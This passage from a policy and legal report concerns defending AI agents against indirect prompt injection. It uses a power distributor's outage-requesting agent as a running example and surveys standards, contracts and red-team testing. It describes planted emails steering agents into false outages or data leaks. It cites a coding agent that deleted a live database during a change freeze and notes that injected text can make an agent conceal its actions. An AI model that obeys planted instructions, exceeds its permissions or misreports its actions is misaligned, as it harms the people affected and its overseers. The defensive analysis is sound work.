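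ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the government would soon update the British code to match, so a British organisation would do better to work from the ETSI text.

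National adoption did not turn ETSI EN 304 223 into law. The Estonian standards body's entry for it lists no directive or regulation, and a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The standard can have influence only through contracts, courts and supervisors.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains thirteen principles, each divided into numbered provisions. To claim conformity, a company has to meet the provisions that use "shall", which are requirements, but it can decline those that use "should", which are recommendations.

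Most provisions apply to "Developers", "System Operators" or both. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, so the term covers both the model developer and the application builder. A System Operator maintains the system or deploys it in its own infrastructure. The distributor is a System Operator, and so is the builder if it deploys the agent for the distributor under contract. "Data Custodians" control the permissions and integrity of the data, which at the distributor would include the team that manages network records.

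ETSI also wants companies to support "Affected Entities" after an incident, but it defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. It is therefore unclear whether a household that loses power because of the agent would qualify.

### What EN 304 223 requires against prompt injection

The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, as one reason AI needs separate attention, and not in any of its provisions. But ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with crafted inputs so that it produces errors or "unintended outcomes". An email containing injected instructions fits this definition more easily than it fits the AI Act's wording about inputs that cause a model to make a mistake.

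| Provision | What it asks for | Who must act | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | A system that can withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Developers and System Operators | Shall |
| 5.1.2-6 | Only the permissions that the function requires, with a risk assessment | Developers and System Operators | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | New threat modelling when a setting or option changes | Developers and System Operators | Shall |
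| 5.1.3-2 | A warning about threats that Developers cannot resolve | Developers warn System Operators, who warn users | Shall |
| 5.1.4-1 | Means of human oversight | Developers, System Operators or both | Should |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Checks and sanitisation of data and inputs | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Fresh evaluation of a released model before use | Developers and System Operators | Shall |
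| 5.2.5-2 | Tests before deployment | System Operators, with Developers' support | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Independent security testers | Developers and System Operators | Should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Sharing of test findings | Developers, with System Operators | Should |
| 5.4.1-2 | New security tests after a major system update | Developers | Should |
| 5.4.2-1 | Logs of system and user actions | System Operators | Shall |
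| 5.4.2-2 | Analysis of those logs | System Operators | Should |

The provision on permissions comes closest to addressing the distributor's original mistake, but might not have prevented it. Like least privilege, it allows any permission the agent's function requires, and this agent's function required the outage tool. A competent risk assessment would have found the path from outside email to that tool. However, the standard then tells System Operators to choose controls based on their cost and the company's own "risk tolerance", so a distributor with a high enough tolerance could keep the tool.

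The first provision in the table looks stricter, but "withstand" presumably covers limiting the damage from an attack as well as resisting it, because ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Assessors need something firmer to work with, and ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to check conformity. In January 2026, techUK described it as still in development.

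Some of the recommendations matter as much as the requirements. System Operators have to keep logs but don't have to read them, so the distributor could conform by storing a year of logs without reading them, even if they would have revealed an attack in its first week. The distributor must test the agent with the builder's support, but the builder doesn't have to share its own test results. The builder has to rerun its evaluations when it moves to a newly released model. Adding a tool can be just as dangerous, but for that the standard calls for new threat modelling and only recommends new tests.

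A buyer can correct this by requiring selected recommendations in the contract. The distributor would gain most from a right to see the builder's test results and a duty to retest whenever someone adds a tool or data source. It should also commit its own staff to reviewing the logs.

The standard never mentions agents, a larger gap that a contract cannot fill as easily. It covers permissions on other systems in one sentence and omits tool calls, stored memory and agents that instruct one another.

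### The Five Eyes controls for agents

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance covers agents in much more depth. Published on 1 May 2026, it arranges more than a hundred recommended practices by stage, and each stage has a main audience.

| Stage | Main audience | Controls that bear on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | A clear order of priority among instructions; fixed limits on what the agent can plan; a separate identity for each agent |
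| Development | Developers and vendors | Injection filters; attack exercises; a list of approved tools; no power for agents to change their own privileges |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Threat modelling; access that grows in phases; agents that stop and ask when uncertain; no write access to logs |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Human approval of high-impact actions; credentials issued only when needed; a permission check on every request |

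The agencies suggest that operators use the design and development lists when choosing a product, so operators can turn the lists into questions for suppliers. For instance, the distributor could ask the builder whether its agent has its own identity or shares an account with the planners. Under the guidance's labels, the builder is normally both developer and vendor. The guidance has no separate label for the model developer, although only the model developer can carry out some of the practices, such as training the model on simulated attacks.

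An example in the guidance shows why permission checks need repeating. An organisation's customer-support agent checks its permissions once, when it starts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component supplied by another company, and the agent still relies on the old approval. The attacker can then use it to reach account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would give the organisation a chance to stop the attacker.

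But a permission check doesn't stop a request that the agent is entitled to make. The distributor's original agent had permission to request outages, so checking its identity every time would have changed nothing. The agencies address this by recommending separate roles, such as a "Reader" that takes in information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions. The redesigned agent works much the same way, except that a planner has replaced the Actuator for outages.

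The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This recommendation needs more caution, because one injected instruction may mislead all of the agents if they run on the same model and read the same email. The approval is a stronger safeguard if the second agent receives only a structured request and the distributor's own records.

The guidance doesn't rank its controls by how much protection they give. It gives injection filters the same status as limits on privileges, although the agencies concede that input controls only partly mitigate common risks. A small company that cannot adopt a hundred practices at once can get a better idea of the priorities from CISA's short announcement (2026), which emphasises a few practices, including restricted access, layered defences and threat modelling.

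### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has completed one document that deals directly with prompt injection, the 24 March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2). The taxonomy separates direct from indirect prompt injection and sorts injections by the attacker's aim. EchoLeak was an attack on privacy, while an email that triggered a false outage request would be an attack on integrity, which stops the system from doing its job correctly.

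NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences provides a shared vocabulary for contracts, where two companies may otherwise disagree about what "prompt injection" includes. NIST also suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input, but the taxonomy imposes no requirements.

NIST's other two projects are meant to turn such knowledge into instructions. The first adapts to AI the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations use to plan their security. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft, which covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attacks that use AI. According to NIST, participants at a workshop that month discussed whether the text could stay stable over time, which is a reasonable worry because attacks change so quickly. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. NIST's *Cyber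 SI Profile*, the project's web page, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

The second project would be more useful to someone writing a specification. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains security controls for all kinds of computer systems. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, adapts them to a particular technology and fills in values the catalogue leaves open. For example, under the catalogue an organisation reviews privileges at intervals it chooses. An overlay for agents could set the interval, or require a review whenever someone connects a new tool.

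NIST has not yet published a control overlay for language models or agents. In August 2025 it proposed five overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the one for predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applications. On 2 December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlays for language models and agents as proposed use cases and offered only that outline. The project's list of related documents, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), contains only one finished publication, the attack taxonomy.

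The project's new name could mislead readers. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October. NIST did not change earlier documents, so the project now appears as both COSAiS and COSIS. The new name does not reflect a change in what the systems can do, since "Predictive SI" still includes loan scoring. Anyone who cites a NIST document in a contract should give its number and date, and should avoid promising to follow an agent overlay that NIST has yet to write.

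### The standard being written for Article 15

prEN 18282, the draft European standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, may turn out to be the most important text for the application builder. Unlike EN 304 223, it could eventually provide a presumption of conformity.

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) separately defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which the AI Act names. If the final text keeps these definitions, a provider will find it very hard to argue that Article 15 of the Act doesn't cover prompt injection.

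The draft also defines data poisoning more broadly than usual, to include poisoning data that a system uses or retrieves while running, which could cover a planted email. Article 15 of the Act lists data poisoning, so under this definition the list would include indirect injection. A standard can't amend the Act, but a court might well find this reading persuasive.

The draft sets out measures in more detail for some attacks than for others. It has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, and it treats the other attacks listed in Article 15 in much the same way. It covers all the threats particular to generative models in one undivided clause of about a page at most. Providers may also replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. That flexibility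 is sensible while defences are immature, but it makes the quality of the justification decisive.

CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, and its forecast publication date is 12 January 2027. The Commission would then have to list the standard in the Official Journal before anyone could rely on the presumption. Even if the standard is published on time, builders will have less than eleven months before the duties for critical infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027.

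CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to speed up development, standards for the AI Act can skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. The drafting committee will then deal with any comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a commenter who finds the clause on generative models not detailed enough will have to wait for the second edition.

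### ISO/IEC 27090 and the OWASP lists

Companies that sell worldwide may prefer an international text. ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, came out on 14 October 2026. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and it describes security threats, their consequences and ways to detect and mitigate them. Its official summary, reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, mentions data poisoning and model theft but not prompt injection. The standard gives guidance and sets no requirements, so a contract that demands only "compliance with ISO/IEC 27090" would be difficult to enforce.

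Software developers are more likely to know the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of common security weaknesses. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. That entry describes the outage tool better than the prompt injection entry does. A separate 2026 list for agents begins with hijacking an agent's goals and also covers misusing its tools and poisoning its memory.

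ASD's ACSC recommends OWASP's material for threat modelling but warns that the language-model list may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's newer list, which the agencies include in their further reading, covers some of those attacks.

Because the OWASP top ten lists are popular, lawyers sometimes write software contracts in which the builder promises that the product has none of the weaknesses on one of them. A builder can honestly promise that for SQL injection, but nobody can for prompt injection. The distributor would do better to require the builder to test for each entry on the list and report the results.

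These documents agree on most points, but they are not independent. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the British implementation guide, also helps lead OWASP's language-model list, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The ETSI standard draws on the British code and refers to OWASP and NIST, and the Five Eyes agencies refer to all of them. The documents' agreement shows what the field currently recommends, which a court would want to know when judging reasonable care, but it is much weaker evidence that the controls work.

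### How much risk may remain

A company could read all these documents and still not know when its agent is safe enough. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for the AI Act's risk management duties, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so in practice the company selling the agent decides how much risk is acceptable.

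The draft's wording closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which has the same rule. The rule works reasonably well in that field, partly because other standards set numerical limits for particular hazards, such as how much current may leak from a device into a patient. Regulators also have decades of experience with manufacturers' judgments. A builder deciding how much prompt injection risk to accept has no such limits or regulatory experience to rely on.

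The usual defence is that nobody can set a limit without an agreed way to measure the risk. ASD's ACSC supports this, warning that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The strictness of a rule that allowed one successful attack in a hundred would depend heavily on who chose the attacks. The rule would also treat an agent that drafts press releases the same as one that can cut off a ventilator.

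This is a good argument against a percentage, but a standard can limit risk in other ways. For example, it could forbid dangerous actions based on untrusted text alone, which requires no estimate of how often an attack would succeed. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial security grade protection by the kind of attacker it should stop, from someone who causes harm by accident to a well-funded specialist team. A similar scale for agents would at least let buyers specify the protection they want, although testers would still have to agree on how to imitate each attacker.

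ETSI's reliance on the operator's risk tolerance is harder to defend. The distributor might decide that one false outage every ten years is cheaper than employing planners to check requests. The person on the ventilator bears most of that risk and has no say in the decision. The draft risk management standard is better in this respect because it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations.

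For critical systems, regulators should set the minimum themselves. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also calls for further official guidance to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes. Until then, the distributor can write its own limits and ask its board to approve them, since NIS2 already requires the board to approve its security measures. The limits should describe events that must not happen. For example, no outside text may cause an outage unless a planner has checked the job against the distributor's own records, and no report of a damaged line may wait more than fifteen minutes for a person to read it.

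## Dividing the duties between developer, builder and operator

The distributor's board can decide that no outside text may cause an outage, but the distributor cannot enforce that limit alone. The application builder designed the agent, and the model developer's training determines how readily the model follows a planted instruction. The three companies need to agree on each company's duties before an attack, because afterwards each will have a plausible reason to blame the others.

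### Four tests for placing a duty

A security duty could go to whoever controls the weakness, whoever has the information about it, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply or whoever can best bear the loss. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, ask a similar question about AI agents: "Who is best able to prevent harms?"

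These tests point to different companies for the false outage. Only the model developer can retrain the model, so it controls the underlying weakness. The information is split between the developer, which knows how often planted instructions succeed in its own tests, and the distributor, which knows which homes have ventilators. The distributor can prevent the harm most cheaply. Removing the outage tool takes a few hours of its planners' time a month, and the agent then cannot request an outage however the model behaves. A large model developer could absorb the loss far more easily than a start-up that builds agents.

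The party best placed to carry the duty can change with the attack. In EchoLeak, Microsoft was the best candidate because it ran the product, had the most control and information, and could most easily prevent the attack. It could also repair the product without making it less useful to customers.

The ability to bear a loss is a poor guide to who should prevent it. A rich company with no influence over the distributor's permissions does not make an outage less likely by promising to pay for one. The most useful test for a critical system is who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but this test can mislead when applied to one customer at a time. Withdrawing a tool costs one distributor very little. If 10,000 operators must each guard against the same weakness, better training by the developer may cost less in total. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the newer models resisted injection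 far better than an older one. An operator gets that kind of improvement by changing models, so developers should have a duty to keep improving resistance.

### The operator chose the use

Model developers put most of the duty on their customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf. Customers decide what access and authority to give an agent, and must set appropriate limits and oversight that suits the possible consequences. The British regulators in the DRCF take much the same view of companies that deploy agents.

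The best argument for this position is that the danger depends on how the model is used. The same model might draft press releases in one office and request outages in another, and its developer may not know about either. An operator that is responsible for the result has a reason to find out the worst thing the agent could do, and to refuse a product it cannot control.

But this makes the operator responsible for a weakness that it can neither inspect nor repair. Microsoft's customers had no practical way to find EchoLeak, and a small hospital has little hope of negotiating a better product. Defenders of the position can reply that an operator can still limit permissions or decline to buy. That is a good answer for the outage tool, but a weak one when the flaw lies inside a product that the operator is using as its supplier intended.

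### The developer sells a known flaw

The security blog secureagentics argues that model developers sell a technology with a security flaw they know they cannot fix, then disclaim liability for it. The blog says a model differs from a hammer, whose manufacturer owes nothing to a customer who hits their own thumb, because a model can read outside text and treat it as instructions.

The main example in the secureagentics blog is an accident in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which covered more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. There was no attacker, but secureagentics expects that if a British financial firm had lost personal data this way, the data protection regulator would have pursued the firm and not Replit. But in a report the blog quotes, the regulator wrote that placing responsibility for governance on end users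 is "unlikely to be workable in all cases".

Anat Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, takes a more moderate view in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. She thinks the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The practical case for starting with the developer is strong, because the developer can see attacks on many customers and protect all of them with one round of training. A developer that never pays for a successful injection has less reason to fund that training.

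The main objection to making the developer pay for every injection is that it cannot remove the flaw and does not choose the tools. The developer would in effect insure customers against harm done through the permissions they grant, including reckless ones, and it might charge more for harmless uses to cover the cost. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tells Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI companies liable without proof of fault, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

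Supporters can answer that the developer's duty could be narrower. A developer can test its model, publish honest results and keep improving it without knowing anything about a customer's tools. This is convincing, but it means someone else has to control the tools.

### Duties by layer, as in cloud computing

Cloud companies already divide security duties with their customers. The cloud company secures its buildings, its machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while each customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. A similar division for agents would make the model developer responsible for the model, the builder for the product and the operator for permissions and supervision. The AI Act broadly follows this approach, and so does ETSI's standard, which defines separate roles for developers and operators.

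Dividing the duties is appealing because each company answers for what it can change. However, no model developer can promise that its model will withstand prompt injection, whereas a cloud company can promise that its layer is secure because ordinary software separates one customer from another. A failure in the model therefore passes to the builder's product and then to the operator, which is left with whatever the developer and builder did not prevent.

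The cloud's history gives some reason for concern. In 2019 an attacker copied data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's servers. The attacker exploited a badly configured firewall, which was the bank's responsibility, and the OCC fined the bank $80 million. Critics argued that Amazon could have made such a mistake much harder to exploit.

The best reply is to put the boundary at the tool call, where ordinary software can enforce it. The developer then has to reduce how often the model produces harmful tool calls, and the builder and operator have to ensure that such calls cannot do serious damage. This is the most workable of the three positions because it gives each company a duty it can perform. But it only works if every duty has one named owner. Neither the distributor nor its suppliers had clearly accepted responsibility for the original agent.

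### Ten duties at the distributor

In this table, each duty has one responsible party, and the others have to help. The last column lists something the distributor could ask to see.

| Duty | Responsible | Supporting | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing of the model | Model developer | Builder repeats the tests with its own instructions and tools | Attack success rates for the exact model version, including adaptive attacks |
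| Disclosure of known weaknesses | Model developer | Builder passes them on and adds those of its own design | A dated list, with the uses the developer advises against |
| Notice of model changes | Builder | Developer announces new versions and retirement dates | Written notice before the change, with fresh test results |
| Permissions | Distributor | Builder lets each tool be switched off separately | The agent's actual rights in the planning software, checked against an approved list |
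| Tool vetting | Builder | Tool suppliers describe what their tools can change; distributor approves additions | A record for each tool of who can write to it and what it can do |
| Approval rules | Distributor | Builder designs the approval screen | The written rules, and the results of planting bad requests among real ones |
| Logging | Builder | Distributor stores the logs; developer supplies model records where it has them | One past work order traced from the email to the tool call |
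| Monitoring | Distributor | Builder and developer report attacks they see elsewhere | Alerts, each with the name of the person who examined it |
| Incident notice | Builder | Developer warns the builder; distributor contacts the authorities | A deadline in the contract and a tested list of contacts |
| Shutdown | Distributor | Builder supplies the switch | A timed drill in which staff handle the emails by hand |

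The distributor is responsible for the permissions, even though the builder supplied the outage tool, because only the distributor can withdraw the agent's rights in the planning software. The builder is responsible for the logging because the distributor cannot record text that the product never shows it. But ETSI puts the duty to log on the company that operates the system, so the contract should require the builder to produce the records and the distributor to keep them.

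Monitoring is harder to assign. The distributor is best able to recognise an outage request that makes no sense, but it will not know that the same email has already fooled an agent at another utility. The developer might know, depending on how the builder buys the model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say that Anthropic generally has no access to customers' prompts and outputs when Amazon or Google hosts its models, but that it may retain and review data from the use of certain "Covered Models" for safety. The builder should find out which arrangement applies before it promises the distributor any warning from the developer.

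No list of duties will be complete, so the contract needs a rule for anything it omits. A sensible rule would make whoever connects a new tool or source of untrusted content responsible for the resulting attack paths until another party accepts that responsibility in writing. For example, if the distributor's IT department later gave the agent access to a shared calendar, the department would have to work out what a stranger's invitation could make the agent do.

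### What model developers promise

Model developers' standard contracts provide little of this. The customer in these contracts is usually the builder, since the distributor buys the agent and may have no contract with the model developer.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies the model "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether outputs suit the intended use and where a person should review them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 gives customers slightly more protection, including a warranty that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. That warranty helps with prompt injection only if the documentation promises resistance to it.

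| Subject | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Reasonable care for confidential information, including prompts and outputs | Compliance with OpenAI's stated security measures; an audit report once a year on request |
| Warranty of quality | None | The service matches its documentation |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
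| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Those related to its applications or content, or to use that breaches the agreement |

OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured the new version in August. The new agreement still excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and according to ConductAtlas's automated summary, it still limits recovery to twelve months' payments.

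Anthropic's security promises mostly concern its own computers and staff. It also offers customers audit reports such as SOC 2, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. A developer could keep all these promises and its model could still follow an instruction in a contractor's email.

The last row of the table concerns indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs if an outsider sues. Anthropic requires its customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to their "Inputs", which it defines as anything the customer or its users submit to the service. A poisoned email that the distributor's agent passes to the model is arguably an input, so if a household sued Anthropic over the outage, the builder might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages. There are exceptions for claims that arise from Anthropic's own violations of law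 or breach of the agreement, and no court seems to have ruled on such a case. The twelve-month limit caps Anthropic's liability to the builder but does not apply to indemnities, so there is no cap on what the builder might owe under the indemnity.

The protection is even weaker for features that have not been fully released. Anthropic caps its liability for beta services at the lesser of $1,000 and twelve months' fees. Google Cloud caps its liability for comparable offerings at $25,000, and both companies exclude them from their indemnities. Developers often introduce new agent features as previews. A critical system should not depend on a preview feature, so the distributor should ask the builder whether its product does.

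### Contracts that match the table

The distributor's contract with the builder has to set out most of the duties, and the builder can safely promise only what it can do itself or obtain from its own suppliers. For duties that depend on suppliers, the builder needs matching clauses in its contracts with them, which lawyers call "back-to-back" terms. Data protection contracts already use this arrangement. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, for example, requires OpenAI to impose comparable obligations on the subcontractors that handle customers' data. OpenAI remains liable for what they do, subject to the agreement's limits on liability.

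A builder that promises the distributor 30 days' warning of model changes may be unable to keep that promise, because the developer may not have to warn the builder. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers only of updates that materially reduced what the service could do. An update that made injection easier but left every function working would not have required notice. The builder therefore needs a fixed model version, or it has to test the agent continually and switch it off when the results get worse.

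The distributor will also want the builder to examine any other company's app before connecting it to the agent as a tool. OpenAI's terms make app developers responsible for the security of their own interfaces, but OpenAI does not verify other companies' apps, and it warns customers to enable only those they know and trust.

A builder also needs permission to test. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", which a realistic injection test may well involve trying to do. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests themselves but forbids them from letting anyone else run them. Whether an independent security test counts as a benchmark is debatable, so the builder should get written consent before hiring a tester.

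The developer may also shut the agent down. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes there is an attack on its services, and it accepts no liability for losses that follow. That may be the right response to a serious attack, but the distributor could lose its agent when storms have brought down lines across the county. The drill in the table should include a suspension that nobody at the distributor requested.

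Liability limits also restrict how much of a loss each company can pass up the chain. Suppose a false outage costs the distributor €2 million. The distributor pays the builder €300,000 a year, the builder pays the model developer €40,000 a year, and each contract limits liability to a year's fees. Even if every claim succeeds, the distributor recovers €300,000 and bears the other €1.7 million, while the builder recovers €40,000 and bears €260,000. But the developer might pay nothing, because it could argue that these were indirect losses, which its contract excludes.

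The distributor should try to negotiate a higher liability limit for security failures, as large customers often can. It should not expect the builder to accept unlimited liability, and a small company could not pay a very large claim anyway. Spending money to remove the outage tool protects the distributor better than a clause that is worth little if the builder goes bankrupt.

None of these contracts changes the distributor's duties to its regulator. NIS2 still requires the distributor to manage the risk, and a clause that makes the builder responsible for permissions would only let the distributor sue the builder.

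### What suppliers must share under Article 25

The AI Act partly corrects the imbalance in these contracts. Under paragraph 4 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide, so the duty now expressly covers model developers. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 25 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

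A builder whose agent is high-risk needs the developer's injection test results to show that the agent is resilient under Article 15, and could use paragraph 4 to ask for them. The standard terms look inadequate for this. Anthropic requires customers to answer its reasonable requests for information about their compliance with its usage policy, but its main terms don't require it to answer customers' requests. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small builders most.

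The division of duties is less clear when the builder buys the model through another company. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares two arrangements. In the first, every supplier reports directly to the provider of the high-risk system. In the second, each company obtains information from its own suppliers and passes it on. He prefers the second because a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier it has never heard of. An agent may also call a search engine or another web service whose owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

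Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning that system. He would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market their product for such uses or have knowingly accepted them. His proposal would spare the owner of a search engine duties that make no sense for it. But it could free a model developer that sells only through a cloud company from the duty, although its model affects the agent's behaviour more than anything else. He acknowledges that the Act barely addresses the duties between suppliers further up the chain and calls for official guidance. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow duties for suppliers.

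Schnurr's guide to what a provider may ask for is more helpful to builders. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider can reasonably demand about it, so a builder could ask the model developer for much more than it could ask its calendar software supplier. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could report details of unrepaired vulnerabilities to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to every customer. That makes sense for a newly discovered attack, but it doesn't justify withholding an overall attack success rate, which would help an attacker very little.

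Before the Omnibus became law, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable. A builder should check the penalty provisions in the final text before relying on the threat of a fine.

### When the operator becomes the provider

Under Article 25, the distributor can also become the provider by rebranding the system, substantially modifying it or changing its purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's text allows for a contract that allocates the obligations differently in the case of rebranding, but has no such wording for the other two cases.

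If the distributor makes a letter-drafting agent high-risk by connecting it to the outage-planning software, the builder stops being the provider of that system but must help the distributor to comply. The Omnibus made this duty more specific by requiring the builder, where relevant, to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give the distributor access for testing. Prompt injection is a known failure mode of any agent that reads email.

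However, the builder owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the product's terms can leave the distributor with all of the provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. The exception is fair to a builder that never meant its letter-writing product to be connected to a power network, but it means the distributor has to read the product's terms before connecting a new tool.

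### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. A builder that does this may have no supplier to negotiate with. It gets a standard licence, which typically disclaims all warranties, and the developer may not know the builder exists.

Article 25 exempts suppliers that release tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The Act therefore seems to require a written agreement between the builder and the model's developer, even if they have never been in contact. Under Schnurr's narrower reading, the developer would owe the builder nothing. Requiring an agreement would also be inconsistent with Article 53, which excuses the developers of most open-source models from preparing technical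 documentation for the builders who use them.

When a builder gets the model from a distributor instead of using a hosted service, the duties assigned to the model developer pass to the builder. The builder has to test the model itself and look for newly published weaknesses, because nobody is obliged to warn it. It can also retrain the model, which the customer of a hosted service can do only within the supplier's limits. But a small company may lack the skill to make a model more resistant to injection, and careless retraining can make it less resistant.

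Open weights also have advantages. The model changes only if the builder replaces it, so the distributor need not worry about unannounced updates. The builder can keep complete logs, and no outside company can suspend the service during a storm. For an operator that values continuity, these benefits may outweigh the loss of a supplier whose contract promised little about injection.

A cloud company that hosts the model can restore part of the missing contract by agreeing to keep a particular version available, store logs and report attacks, though it may be no more able than the builder to improve the model. Axios raises the question of which party should pay when an agent running on a cloud-hosted open model harms an outside company. Whatever a court would decide, before buying the agent the distributor can require the builder to accept the developer's duties in writing. If the builder refuses,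 the distributor should give the agent only permissions that would be safe even if the model followed every instruction it read.

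## Testing the defences

The distributor can find out whether its agent's permissions are safe by attacking the agent, or hiring someone to attack it, before an outsider does. A useful test has seven steps.

1. Name the outcomes that would count as harm.
2. Assemble the whole product, with its real tools, permissions and checks.
3. Decide what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.
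4. Run a fixed set of attacks, then let testers adapt new ones to the defences.
5. Repeat each attack, because a model can respond differently to the same text.
6. Measure how much ordinary work the defences block or delay.
7. Test again when the system changes.

Testers usually summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Nearly every choice in the list affects that rate, so it means little without a description of the test.

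### What to test

"The agent followed a planted instruction" is too broad a definition of a successful attack, because it treats a rude reply the same as a power cut. For the redesigned agent, the distributor could name four harmful outcomes: an outage request that no planner has checked, a leak of network records or customer details, a report of a damaged line that nobody reads in time, and a work order for equipment outside the job. The tester should confirm each outcome from the records of the planning software or the mail server. The agent's own account is poor evidence, since an injected instruction can tell it to hide what it did.

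The tester should attack the product as the distributor runs it, because the parts around a model can make it weaker as well as stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a safeguard against misuse that apparently made the product easier to hijack. A classifier spots requests that might involve hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of coding agents, the older model answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 may have been easier cases, since the classifier had let them through, but Anthropic also blames the switch to the older model.

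At the distributor, this means testing a copy of the agent with the same model version, settings and account rights, connected to a dummy version of the planning software. The planners should take part too, with planted requests mixed in with their real ones. The tester needs to record every setting. Gray Swan, the security company that supplied Anthropic's automated attacker, found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering, because a default had changed.

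### What the attacker knows

The attacker could be a stranger who has only an email address, or a contractor who has seen job numbers and the agent's replies. A former employee of the builder might know which checks the form must pass. Testing against the best-informed of these attackers is safest, because designs leak, and a defence that relies on secrecy then fails.

A test also needs limits on the number of attempts, the time available and how much the attacker learns from each failure. The redesigned agent sends a standard reply when an email passes its checks, so an outsider can tell which attempts got through. The tester should get the same replies. A test that allows one attempt per attack is far too lenient if the real attacker could send two emails a week for a year.

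### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

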